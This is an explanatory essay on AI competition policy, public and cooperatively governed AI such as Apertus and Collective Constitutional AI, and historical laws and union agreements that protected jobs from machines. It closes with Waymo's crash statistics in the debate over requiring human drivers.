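Nvidia abandoned its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after the FTC sued to block it. Regulators have found smaller deals harder to review. Nvidia's purchase of Run, whose software helps companies use AI chips efficiently, fell below the EU's threshold for review, and the European Commission examined it only because Italy's competition authority had flagged it, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Faces EU Antitrust Scrutiny Over Planned Acquisition of AI Startup Run*. The Commission approved it without conditions. Companies can also hire a start-up's engineers and license its technology instead of buying it, as Nvidia did with the chip maker Groq. Such deals usually don't require a filing with American regulators, according to Mondaq's *FTC And DOJ Divide Responsibility Over AI Antitrust Oversight*.

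The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. The act covers services such as search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but has no separate category for AI models. Adding one would take new legislation. The Commission had to review the act by May 2026, and asked in its consultation how well the rules suited AI. Meanwhile it has tried to apply the existing categories. In November 2025 it opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers, and in January 2026 it began to specify how Google must open Android features to rival AI services and share search data with them.

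The dispute over WhatsApp shows why access to customers matters as much as access to chips. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business service from January 2026, while keeping its own assistant in the app. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December to suspend the ban. The European Commission opened its own case that month, and in February said it intended to order Meta to restore access during the investigation. Both authorities relied on ordinary competition law rather than the Digital Markets Act. In March Meta offered rivals access in Europe for a year, for a fee, which shifted the dispute from access to price. Access duties often run into this problem, because a high enough price has the same effect as a ban.

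Portability duties require a company to let customers take their data elsewhere, and interoperability duties require its products to work with those of rivals. A US judge imposed both duties on Google's advertising business in September 2026, with six years of monitoring, but refused to break up the business, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A similar order for AI providers could let customers export their instructions, logs and training examples. Exporting a customized model would be harder because it contains the provider's technology.

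*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, goes further and proposes treating parts of the industry like railroads or electric utilities. Legislators could separate the industry's layers, for example by barring a cloud company from owning a model developer. The United States did something similar in 1906, when it barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that they couldn't favor their own coal over a competitor's. Separation would remove the motive for favoritism, but it might cut developers off from the companies best able to finance them. A cloud company could also get around a ban on ownership with a long contract that gave it much the same control.

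Legislators could also impose a duty to serve, requiring providers to supply every customer on equal terms. OpenAI would then have had to keep supplying Cursor unless it could show a violation by Cursor itself, not just by other companies that Musk owned. Such a duty could force providers to supply customers they should refuse, especially with models that can help with cyberattacks, and an exception for those customers could become a pretext for refusing others. An independent body that reviewed refusals within days would limit both problems. Public computing centers would offer customers another supplier without forcing any company to serve them.

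### Whether competition preserves human influence

The case for competition as a public safeguard is strongest at the model layer, where one developer's choices can affect thousands of applications. Gail Slater, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division until February 2026, warned that a foundation model could impose "broad, implicit preferences over a wide swath of GenAI products". If schools, newspapers and law firms all used tools built on one model, they could pick up the same slant without noticing. Competition gives them alternatives. It also makes governments harder to pressure, since they can change suppliers, and reduces the profits that a dominant company can spend on lobbying.

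But cheaper AI also makes it more profitable to replace people. If ten firms like those in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model each pay workers $100 per task and lose $3.50 of their own sales for each task they automate, the price of AI determines how much they automate.

| Price of AI per task | Share of tasks each firm automates |
|---|---|
| $60 | 36.5% |
| $30 | 66.5% |
| $10 | 86.5% |

A monopoly that charged $60 for AI instead of $30 would slow the replacement of workers as much as a $30 automation tax would. But the monopoly would keep the money and could raise or lower the price at any time. A government that wants slower replacement would do better to encourage competition among providers and tax automation itself.

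Competition policy therefore protects customers and governments but does little for workers. It can also make other rules harder to enforce. Officials can place evaluators inside five AI companies more easily than inside 500, and companies with many close rivals find it harder to delay a model for safety reasons.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Rival AI companies could relieve competitive pressure by agreeing to slow down together, but in the United States such an agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint delay in releasing better models looks like a limit on output. Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety when he called for pacing AI development in September 2026.

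Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thinks the combination could protect established companies from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar objection. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, which the companies had already been doing for weeks.

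Much of the disagreement comes from conflating sharing information with agreeing on a pace of development. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Rivals could probably exchange reports of dangerous model behavior on the same basis, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that discussions of release dates, training budgets and capabilities come much closer to violating antitrust law.

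Lawyers disagree about whether safety could justify a joint slowdown by AI companies. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law allows restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made their position worse by presenting the slowdown as the goal. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he thinks they should have developed safety protocols together and let any delay follow from that work.

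The most difficult precedent for AI companies that want to limit competition for safety reasons is a 1978 Supreme Court case. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. The AI companies would be making much the same argument, although they describe a far greater danger.

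A common safety standard also creates a risk that AI companies will agree not to exceed it. The European Commission fined carmakers that had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then made a similar agreement not to do better than the law required.

Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel, but the panel's answers were close to what officials of both parties had said. Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, has invited AI companies to bring him specific concerns. A company can also ask the department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed plan. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation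 between competitors, which dated from 2000. They were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

Guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits, in which successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. In September 2026 subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow development. As The Legal 500 describes it, the complaint relies on Amodei's call and other executives' public support for it. Public support alone is weak evidence of an agreement, so the suit may fail, but the suit still gives companies a reason to avoid making a real agreement. A federal law on joint research offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

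Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the pace of development itself, since companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring with one another. That would also let voters influence the pace, which a private agreement would leave to a few executives. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this kind of regulation to an exemption, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe.

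## Public, cooperative and democratically governed AI

A law that sets the pace of AI development still leaves private companies to build the systems and decide how they behave. Some proposals would change who builds the systems, while others would leave the companies in place but let the public help decide what the systems do.

| Arrangement | Who decides what the system does | How a citizen's view reaches it |
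|---|---|---|
| Public ownership of models or computers | Officials or publicly employed researchers | Elections, budgets and consultations |
| Cooperative ownership | A board that the members elect | A member's vote |
| Public say over private AI | The company | Surveys and assemblies, which the company can usually ignore |

Public ownership here means that the government runs the AI system, unlike the public stakes in AI companies discussed earlier, which mostly bring in money. Each citizen has only remote influence over the system, since few people vote for a government because of its AI policy. Members of a cooperative vote more directly, but only on systems the cooperative can afford to run.

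### Switzerland's Apertus

Apertus is a family of language models from two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing center. The first models, released in September 2025, have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Most companies that release open-weight models keep the training data secret, but the Apertus team published its data and code along with the weights, so outsiders can check what went into the models. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, leaving out websites whose owners had opted out.

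The larger Apertus model scored 69.6 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while Meta's Llama 3.3, also with 70 billion parameters, scored 87.5. On school mathematics problems, Apertus scored 77.6 and Llama 3.3 scored 94.8. Apertus's best results were on multilingual tests, and it had the top score in the comparison on one of them. But before its final stage of training, it trailed Llama 3.1 even on questions about Switzerland, 60.2 percent to 68.6. The Llama models were from 2024, and the best commercial models were already well ahead of them.

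Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, handles images and audio and accepts texts four times as long, according to DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate confidential government documents without sending them to an outside company. A newsroom in Basel uses it to search the cantonal parliament's debates for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Ibrahim's *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (2026) reports more than four million downloads but also weaknesses on key tasks that still make Apertus less competitive. Version 2.0 is in training and due in 2027.

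The public had little part in deciding how Apertus should behave. The team wrote a charter of 11 principles, then asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow them. Among those with an opinion, an average of 97.3 percent said yes. This is weak evidence of public control, because few people object to principles like "Preventing Harm" and respondents could not add or remove any. The team then had Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, score Apertus's answers on controversial subjects against the charter, so a foreign company's model judged what counted as following Swiss values. The project plans to open the charter to wider participation.

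### Public computing

Other governments are paying for computers rather than models. In spring 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, or roughly $2 billion a day. The last column of the table shows how long the four companies would take to spend each program's budget at that rate, with a euro at about $1.17.

| Program | Budget | Time for the four companies to spend as much |
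|---|---|---|
| Operations center of the US national research resource | $35 million over five years | 25 minutes |
| New York's Empire AI | $400 million | 5 hours |
| EU "gigafactories", firm EU money | About €1 billion | 14 hours |
| EU "gigafactories", maximum public money | €10 billion | 6 days |
| California's CalCompute | No construction budget yet | Not applicable |

Not all of the companies' spending is for AI, and most of the public programs serve researchers, who don't need as much computing power as a commercial data center provides. Still, none of these budgets is large enough for a government to build a leading model every year.

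The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024 and has supported more than 800 projects, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. More than 25 private partners have taken part, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, so researchers who want independence from these companies partly depend on their contributions. The National Science Foundation is now making the program permanent (GovExec 2026). Bruch (2026) gives the budget for its new operations center. Senators have reintroduced a bill to establish the program in law, which would make it harder for a later administration to end.

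CalCompute would be a public computing cluster for start-ups and nonprofit researchers, according to Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025). It first appeared in an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The AI safety law he signed a year later calls for a consortium to plan it, with a report due by January 1, 2027, but that part takes effect only when legislators fund it.

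The EU's plan is the largest. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 advanced AI processors each and three with at least 100,000. It expects €20 billion of private money on top of €10 billion of public money. But only about €1 billion of EU money is committed, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), and the rest of the public money depends on member states and the next long-term EU budget. The deadline for the larger sites has moved from November 12 to December 3 and then to December 30, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Bids for the medium-sized sites are due in February 2027.

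According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), consortia rather than the public will build and operate the EU's AI gigafactories, and the EU and 18 member states will buy computing time on them. Spain's consortium, for example, includes the national and Catalan governments, a bank, a construction company and the telecom company Telefónica. Governments will therefore influence how the computing time they buy is used, but not necessarily the rest. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American chip companies to supply the sites, so Europe would depend less on American clouds but still need American chips.

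### Collective Constitutional AI

The best-known trial of giving the public a say over a private AI system took place in 2023. Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges its own answers against a written list of principles and is trained to favor the answers that fit them. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, wanted to see what would happen if the public wrote the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which had five steps.

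1. The researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans who roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region.
2. On an online platform called Polis, participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers looked for statements that both groups supported.
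4. The researchers removed duplicates and rewrote the remaining statements as principles.
5. They trained one model on these principles and another on Anthropic's own, then compared them.

Polis measures agreement across groups by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees. If 90 percent of an 800-person group and 10 percent of a 200-person group support a statement, it has a 74 percent majority but scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement with 70 percent support in each group scores 0.49, so it ranks higher despite having fewer supporters.

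About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's list. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions the researchers tested, such as age and disability.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes these results as a sign that alignment could become more democratic, but objects that principles chosen by most participants would govern everyone. Polis's scoring partly answers this objection by protecting minorities that vote together, but it does not protect people who are too few or too scattered to form a group. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had tested how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle, so a participant whose rule was included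 could not be sure that it changed the model's behavior.

Anthropic was free to ignore the result. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, but the public model remained an experiment.

### Assemblies and whether they bind anyone

Citizens' assemblies bring together people chosen by lottery, give them evidence and time, and ask them for recommendations. The most effective one on AI so far was probably Taiwan's. In March 2024 its government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people and selected about 450 of them to discuss online fraud, including advertisements with faked videos of celebrities. Within months the legislature passed a law that made platforms responsible for such advertisements. The assembly had no power to require this, but it gave legislators evidence that people of different political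 views agreed, which made it harder for the platforms to claim that the public opposed regulation.

Exercises organized with companies have had weaker effects. In 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI agents with companies including Meta and Microsoft, in which members of the public in the United States and India discussed how much agents should do without asking. The companies agreed to listen to the participants but did not commit to following their recommendations. The same year, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, then changed its written rules where it agreed with their suggestions and left the others out. No exercise on AI in 2025 or 2026 appears to have bound a government or a company.

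Facebook once promised to follow user votes on its policies if at least 30 percent of active users took part. In December 2012 it held a vote on a proposal that included abolishing these votes. About 670,000 people voted, and 88 percent opposed the changes, but the threshold was some 300 million voters, so Facebook went ahead. A company takes little risk in promising to follow public votes if it sets the turnout threshold high enough.

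An assembly chosen by lottery avoids this problem because it needs only a few hundred people, whom the organizer can pay to attend. Companies could commit to publishing a reason for every recommendation they reject, as governments often do. Legislators could go further and put an assembly's proposals to a referendum, as Ireland did with abortion in 2018.

### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

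OpenAI is one of two leading AI companies with a body that is supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 percent of the shares in the business. The foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors, and its safety and security committee can require safeguards or stop a model's release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made these terms a condition of accepting the restructuring. They also required directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions about safety.

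The main weakness is that nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board after the restructuring, so removing the board would have meant removing themselves. The computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee, was an exception. Citizens have indirect influence because voters in both states elect the attorneys general, who can sue if OpenAI breaks its commitments.

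Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a few trustees, who hold no financial stake in the company. They can choose a majority of its directors, and their appointees reportedly became a majority in April 2026. The trustees also choose their own successors, so the public has no part in selecting trustees. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

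The clearest test of the trust came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. Under the company's policy, the board approves such changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees could advise against the change but not veto it. Their advice doesn't appear to be public, and they may have softened the new version or agreed with it.

There seems to be no public case of either body overruling management in 2026. Both may still have an effect, because executives may avoid proposals they expect the directors to reject. But outsiders can't distinguish a committee that influences decisions privately from one that approves everything. If a company delays a model, for example, they can't tell whether its safety committee insisted or its executives had already decided. Publishing the committee's votes later, with security details removed, would show which.

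### A cooperative that works

READ-COOP, based in Austria, runs Transkribus, an AI service that turns handwritten historical documents into searchable text. Archives, universities and individuals buy shares in the cooperative, and European cooperative law normally gives each member one vote regardless of how many shares they own. Members elect the board and can vote on how to use the profits. An archive that depends on Transkribus can therefore oppose a price increase as a member of the cooperative.

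The cooperative benefited from EU research grants, which paid for much of the service's early development before the cooperative took over in 2019. It also serves a small market, reading old handwriting, in which the users hold the scarce resource, transcribed manuscripts for training. Most people who use the service haven't joined the cooperative, so they have no vote. A cooperative could hardly finance a leading general model this way, because investors who put up billions of dollars usually want votes in proportion to their money.

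A data trust would let people influence an AI system without owning it. Trustees would hold the rights to, say, patients' records and let companies train AI on them only under terms the patients accepted. The Swiss cooperative MIDATA already lets its account holders decide which research projects may use their health data. A trust would have little bargaining power, though, if companies could get similar data elsewhere, for example by buying records from hospitals.

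### Public AI that is good enough

An obvious objection to public AI is that it lags behind private AI. The University of California announced a new agreement with OpenAI in November 2026, and its spokesman told CalMatters that OpenAI's models were more advanced than open-weight ones (*Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers*, 2026). Defenders reply that a public system can give its owner bargaining power without matching the best private one. UC San Diego runs its own platform, partly on open-weight models, and its director of AI strategy says those models are adequate for the "vast majority" of users.

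Suppose a university pays $10 a month for each of 100,000 users, the minimum price in the University of California's previous OpenAI contract. That is $12 million a year, and if the provider tripled its price, the bill would be $36 million. If the university had its own system that was good enough for 90 percent of users, it could move them to that system and keep 10,000 commercial licenses for $3.6 million a year. The provider would lose 70 percent of its revenue from the university by raising the price, so it probably wouldn't. The university would have this protection even if most people kept using the commercial product.

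The threat is credible only if the system is already running and staff know how to use it. California's community colleges have asked the state for $21 million for a shared network of this kind. They would build it from models such as DeepSeek and Llama, whose makers could stop releasing new versions. Apertus reduces this risk because its makers control every stage of development. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, argues that access to foreign AI isn't guaranteed, and Blick's *Apertus 2.0* gives the example of Anthropic blocking access to Claude in June because of US export controls.

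A public model that is merely good enough may not suffice where small differences in performance decide who wins, as in cybersecurity or financial trading. In that case, a public option would protect schools and ordinary offices, but the most powerful institutions would still depend on private models. A public option also does little for workers, since Ticino's translators could lose work to Apertus as easily as to a commercial system.

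Political capture is a more serious objection to public ownership than poor performance. A government that owns the model used by students and officials could slant its answers or cut off its funding. An independent board offers only limited protection. The United States created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting to keep politicians out of programming, but Congress withdrew $1.1 billion of its funding in 2025 and the corporation shut down. Apertus is better protected against slanted answers because anyone can inspect its training data and keep running an old version if a future government spoils the new one. They would still need someone to pay for improvements.

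## Past laws and agreements that protected human jobs from machines

Most of the measures described so far are too new for anyone to judge their long-term results. But guilds, governments and unions have tried to protect people's work from machines for about four centuries. Some of these attempts lasted for decades, though the most famous reported attempt probably never happened.

### Elizabeth I and the knitting frame

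William Lee invented a machine for knitting stockings, by tradition in 1589. In the popular story, Elizabeth I refused him a patent because his machine would turn her poor subjects into beggars. A 2019 World Bank report and the bestseller *Why Nations Fail* both repeat the story. Conversable Economist's *The Story of William Lee and His Knitting Machine* (2019) traces the queen's words to an 1831 book by Gravenor Henson, a trade union leader who wanted the government to regulate industry for workers' benefit. Henson relied on old stocking makers, one of whom had begun his apprenticeship in 1711, more than a century after the supposed meeting.

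Earlier evidence gives the story little support. A 1677 history of Nottinghamshire, quoted in *William Lee & the Stocking Frame* from Woodborough's Heritage, describes Lee or his brother working the machine in front of the queen and mentions no refusal. According to Costume Historian's *Framework Knitting in England to 1700* (2024), the first document to name Lee dates from 1600, and London's Weavers' Company admitted him in 1609. The machine may have spread slowly simply because it was crude. It reportedly made 8 stitches to the inch at first, while surviving stockings from the period have 15 to 25. England had about 650 frames in 1657 and 8,000 or 9,000 by 1714.

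Even in Henson's version, the queen only declines to give Lee money or a monopoly over the nation's stockings. She doesn't ban the machine, and without a monopoly everyone else would have been free to build it.

### Bans on ribbon looms

Authorities did ban the ribbon loom, also called the engine loom. It let one person weave several ribbons at once, which threatened weavers who made them one at a time. The Luxury Store (2022) repeats a legend that people in Danzig destroyed the first such loom around 1530 and secretly strangled or drowned its inventor. The story comes from an Italian abbé, Lancellotti, who reported it as hearsay in a book that appeared in 1636.

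Karl Marx listed the better-documented bans in *Capital*. The Dutch government restricted the loom in 1623 and 1639, then allowed it under conditions in 1661. Cologne banned it in 1676, and the Holy Roman Emperor banned it throughout Germany in 1685. A later emperor repeated the ban in 1719, which suggests that many weavers were ignoring it. Saxony didn't openly allow the loom until 1765.

The Swiss city of Basel adopted the ribbon loom instead of banning it. Around 1670 its weavers rebuilt a Dutch design, and cottage weavers in the countryside worked the new looms. The Historisches Museum Basel credits the looms with giving the city its advantage over French competitors. Because ribbons are light and easy to smuggle, a city that banned the loom could still lose customers to one that used it.

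Weavers sometimes attacked looms where no authority would ban them. In August 1675, London weavers destroyed at least 85 engine looms belonging to 24 owners within a few days, according to Philobiblon's *The early industrial revolution*, but the looms continued to spread.

*Between Innovation and Resistance* (2024), a study of Italian ribbon makers, notes that historians disagree about how much guilds held back new technology. In a chapter of Epstein and Prak's *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (2008), Ulrich Pfister points out that guilds taught the skills that helped the ribbon loom spread, even when their members opposed the loom.

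Guilds could resist much longer where competitors had trouble reaching the guilds' customers. Worsted weavers in Württemberg, in southwestern Germany, opposed new kinds of cloth through most of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. English and Dutch weavers were more inventive, but trade barriers and transport costs kept them from driving the Württemberg guilds out of business. This hurt customers and the women, Jews and immigrants whom the guilds kept out of the trade.

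### Britain starts protecting the machines

English law once protected some workers from machines. A 1551 act banned gig mills, which raised the nap on woolen cloth, a job that people otherwise did by hand. Workers were still invoking such old laws around 1800. Parliament suspended the woolen laws from 1803 and repealed them in 1809. In 1814 it repealed the Elizabethan rule that people had to serve an apprenticeship before entering many trades.

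Parliament also increased the penalties for breaking machines. From 1788 courts could send people who broke stocking frames to a penal colony for 7 to 14 years. The Luddites began smashing frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. They complained mainly about low pay, untrained workers and shoddy stockings that undercut their own, and according to Atlas Obscura they did not want to return to knitting by hand. The Frame-Breaking Act of March 1812 made the offense punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men for murder, robbery and attacking a mill.

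In 1812 Henson lobbied for a bill against abuses in the stocking trade. The House of Commons passed it, but the House of Lords rejected it. In 1831 he published his story of a queen who had put the knitters' interests first.

Machine-breaking sometimes worked despite the punishments. In 1830 farm workers across southern England destroyed threshing machines, which had taken over their main winter job. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to locate the machines and showed that parishes with them were much more likely to have riots. The authorities executed 19 people and sent nearly 500 to Australia. Even so, the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that many farmers did not return to using the machines on the old scale for years. Farmers had little to gain from the machines because they paid local taxes to support laborers who had no winter work.

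The historian Jeff Horn argues that machine-breaking during the French Revolution slowed mechanization in France because officials feared workers and were less willing than the British to use force against them. War and political upheaval also discouraged French manufacturers, so it's hard to say how much of the delay machine-breaking caused.

### Rules that required a person

Britain's 1865 "red flag" law regulated steam engines on roads. People often remember it as an attempt to protect the horse trade from cars, but it came two decades before the first practical gasoline car. It required each engine to have a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag, and set speed limits of four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Legislators were worried about frightened horses, accidents and damaged roads, though railways and horse owners also benefited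 from the limits on their steam-powered competitors.

Parliament loosened the law in stages. In 1878 it dropped the national requirement for a flag and let the person on foot walk only 20 yards ahead. In 1896, after lobbying by early motorists and carmakers, it stopped requiring a person on foot for vehicles under three tons and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour. The law had protected few jobs, because there were few steam engines on the roads.

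A 1937 agreement protected the jobs of many locomotive firemen in the United States. Firemen shoveled coal into the fireboxes of steam engines, which diesel locomotives don't have. Their union nevertheless persuaded the railroads to carry a fireman on most diesels, arguing that he was a second lookout and could help with the engine. Railroads came to call this featherbedding, or paying for unneeded work.

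The arrangement lasted about 35 years. In 1963 Congress sent the dispute to binding arbitration, and the panel let railroads eliminate about 90 percent of firemen's jobs on freight and yard diesels. Firemen with at least ten years' service could generally stay, while newer ones got other jobs or severance pay. A 1972 agreement settled the rest of the dispute, mostly by letting railroads not replace firemen who left. Railroads had pressed harder for change as they lost business to trucks. The railroads' share of freight between American cities had fallen from about 56 percent in 1950 to 44 percent in 1960.

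New Jersey has banned self-service gasoline since 1949. The official reason was safety, but established station owners also wanted to stop a competitor in Hackensack who let drivers pump their own gas and charged about three cents a gallon less. Oregon passed a similar ban in 1951, relaxed it in rural counties in 2018 and ended it in 2023, leaving New Jersey as the only state with a ban.

Bans on self-service gasoline seem to raise prices only slightly. The economist Vitor Melo estimated that allowing self-service lowered prices in rural Oregon by about 4 cents a gallon. New Jersey drivers buy roughly 4 billion gallons a year, so if the effect is the same there, the state's ban costs them about $160 million annually, or $17 per resident.

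Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek found that American self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than comparable full-service ones. If New Jersey's stations had 20,000 attendants and would have 15,000 without its ban on self-service, drivers would be paying $32,000 a year for each job saved. In a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, 73 percent of the state's residents preferred to have someone else pump their gas.

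### Paying workers to accept machines

In October 1960 the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, led by Harry Bridges, agreed to let employers of Pacific coast dockworkers change work rules and bring in machinery. The rules had limited the weight of each sling load and set the minimum size of work gangs. In return, the employers agreed to pay $29 million into a fund over about five and a half years.

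The agreement promised fully registered dockworkers that they would not be laid off and guaranteed them 35 hours' pay a week if machines reduced their work. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years received $7,920. Less senior workers got much weaker protection. Trade grew so fast that the employers never had to pay the weekly guarantee, and in 1966 the union distributed the unused money, about $1,200 to each fully registered man. Paul Hartman, who studied the agreement, found that the employers had saved several times what they paid in.

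The agreement was popular at first. A second one in 1966 didn't settle who would do the new work of packing and unpacking containers, and dockworkers struck for 134 days in 1971 and 1972, partly over that question. The union survived with far fewer members than it would have needed to move the same cargo by hand, and it can still close every major port on the coast.

New York's newspaper printers resisted for longer and ended up with less control. In 1962 and 1963 they stopped the city's seven main daily papers for 114 days, partly over automated typesetting. Four of the seven had disappeared by 1967, partly because of strikes. In July 1974 the printers' union signed a contract with the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* that ran until 1984. It let the papers automate typesetting as they wished and guaranteed about 1,800 printers jobs for life. The *Times* set its last edition in hot metal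 type in July 1978.

The guarantee seems to have protected those printers well, but it did nothing for the next generation, because the papers had no reason to train anyone for a trade that was ending. The union gave up its control over how fast the composing room changed in exchange for its members' security. Its parent, the International Typographical Union, founded in 1852, merged into a larger union at the start of 1987. The dockworkers kept more of their influence because somebody still had to operate the cranes.

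### India's reserved cloth

India reserved a market for human workers instead of protecting particular jobs. A 1985 law let the government list textiles that only handloom weavers could make, such as certain saris, towels and bedsheets. Anyone who made them on a powerloom risked a fine or up to six months in prison. Powerloom owners challenged the law in court, and the Supreme Court upheld it only in 1993. Three years later the government cut the list from 22 kinds of cloth to 11.

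The reservation has not secured weavers a decent income, though they might have done even worse without it. In the government's 2019–20 census, about two thirds of weavers' households earned less than 5,000 rupees a month, then about $70. The number of handloom workers had fallen from about 6.6 million in 1995 to 3.5 million.

Enforcement was a large part of the problem. Inspectors had to police powerlooms in small workshops all over the country, and most shoppers can't tell a good powerloom copy from handwoven cloth. Handloom weavers also had little bargaining power, since they worked at home in scattered villages and often depended on one merchant for yarn and sales. The law did not change that, so a merchant could keep much of any price increase from the reservation. Many of the powerloom workers restricted by the law were also poor.

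### What the lasting protections had in common

| Protection | How long it lasted | Could outsiders undercut it? | Who defended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's ribbon loom ban | About 80 years in Saxony | Yes, from Basel and the Netherlands | Guilds |
| Firemen on diesels | About 35 years | Partly, by truck | A national union |
| New Jersey's self-service ban | Since 1949 | Only near the state's borders | Station owners and many drivers |
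| Pacific docks | Job guarantees from 1961 | Hardly, as one union covered the coast | A union that could stop trade |
| New York printers | Until each printer left or retired | Partly, by television and suburban papers | A local union |
| India's handloom reservation | Since 1985, with less cloth from 1996 | Yes, by illegal powerlooms | Scattered weavers and politicians |

Protection usually lasted longest where the work was local. Gas for a driver in Newark has to be pumped at the station, and most cargo for Los Angeles has to cross a dock on the Pacific coast. Buyouts worked when the machines saved employers enough money to share and workers could stop the business until they got some of it. Guilds of German ribbon weavers could not stop the looms in Basel, and Indian weavers had little power to disrupt business even though a law protected them. New Jersey's ban on self-service gas is unusual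 because many customers like it, so politicians have little reason to repeal it.

A protection can last for decades without preserving much influence. New Jersey's gas station attendants have jobs but little say over how the stations are run, and if they all quit, the state could let drivers pump their own gas. The dockworkers influenced the terms of mechanization and what happened afterwards because employers still needed them.

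Each of these cases involved a single trade, at a time when there was still plenty of other work that machines couldn't do. A printer's daughter in 1974 could become a nurse, a teacher or a programmer, so a promise that protected her father's job until he retired was enough for the family. If AI learned to do most kinds of work at about the same time, the same promise would protect her father but leave her with no other trade to enter and no union to join.

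## What restrictions cost, and whether those who adopt them can compete

Each of the old job protections covered one trade, so the rest of the economy could bear the cost. Rules that kept people in many kinds of work at once would cost far more, and the cost would rise as AI improved. A country that adopted them would also have to compete with countries that didn't.

### The case against requiring people

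Opponents of rules that require human drivers can estimate the injuries those rules would cause. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (a 95 percent reduction) and 841 fewer crashes with any injury (82 percent) than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. If a large city's ride-hailing drivers covered 100 million miles a year and the same gap held, keeping human drivers would mean about 20 more fatal or serious-injury crashes annually.

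These are Waymo's own figures, and they compare its cars with average motorists, not professional drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers on the first 56.7 million miles, reports 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, with an uncertainty range of 87 to 99 percent. Even if the true benefit were half of what Waymo claims, its cars would have prevented more than 400 injury crashes.

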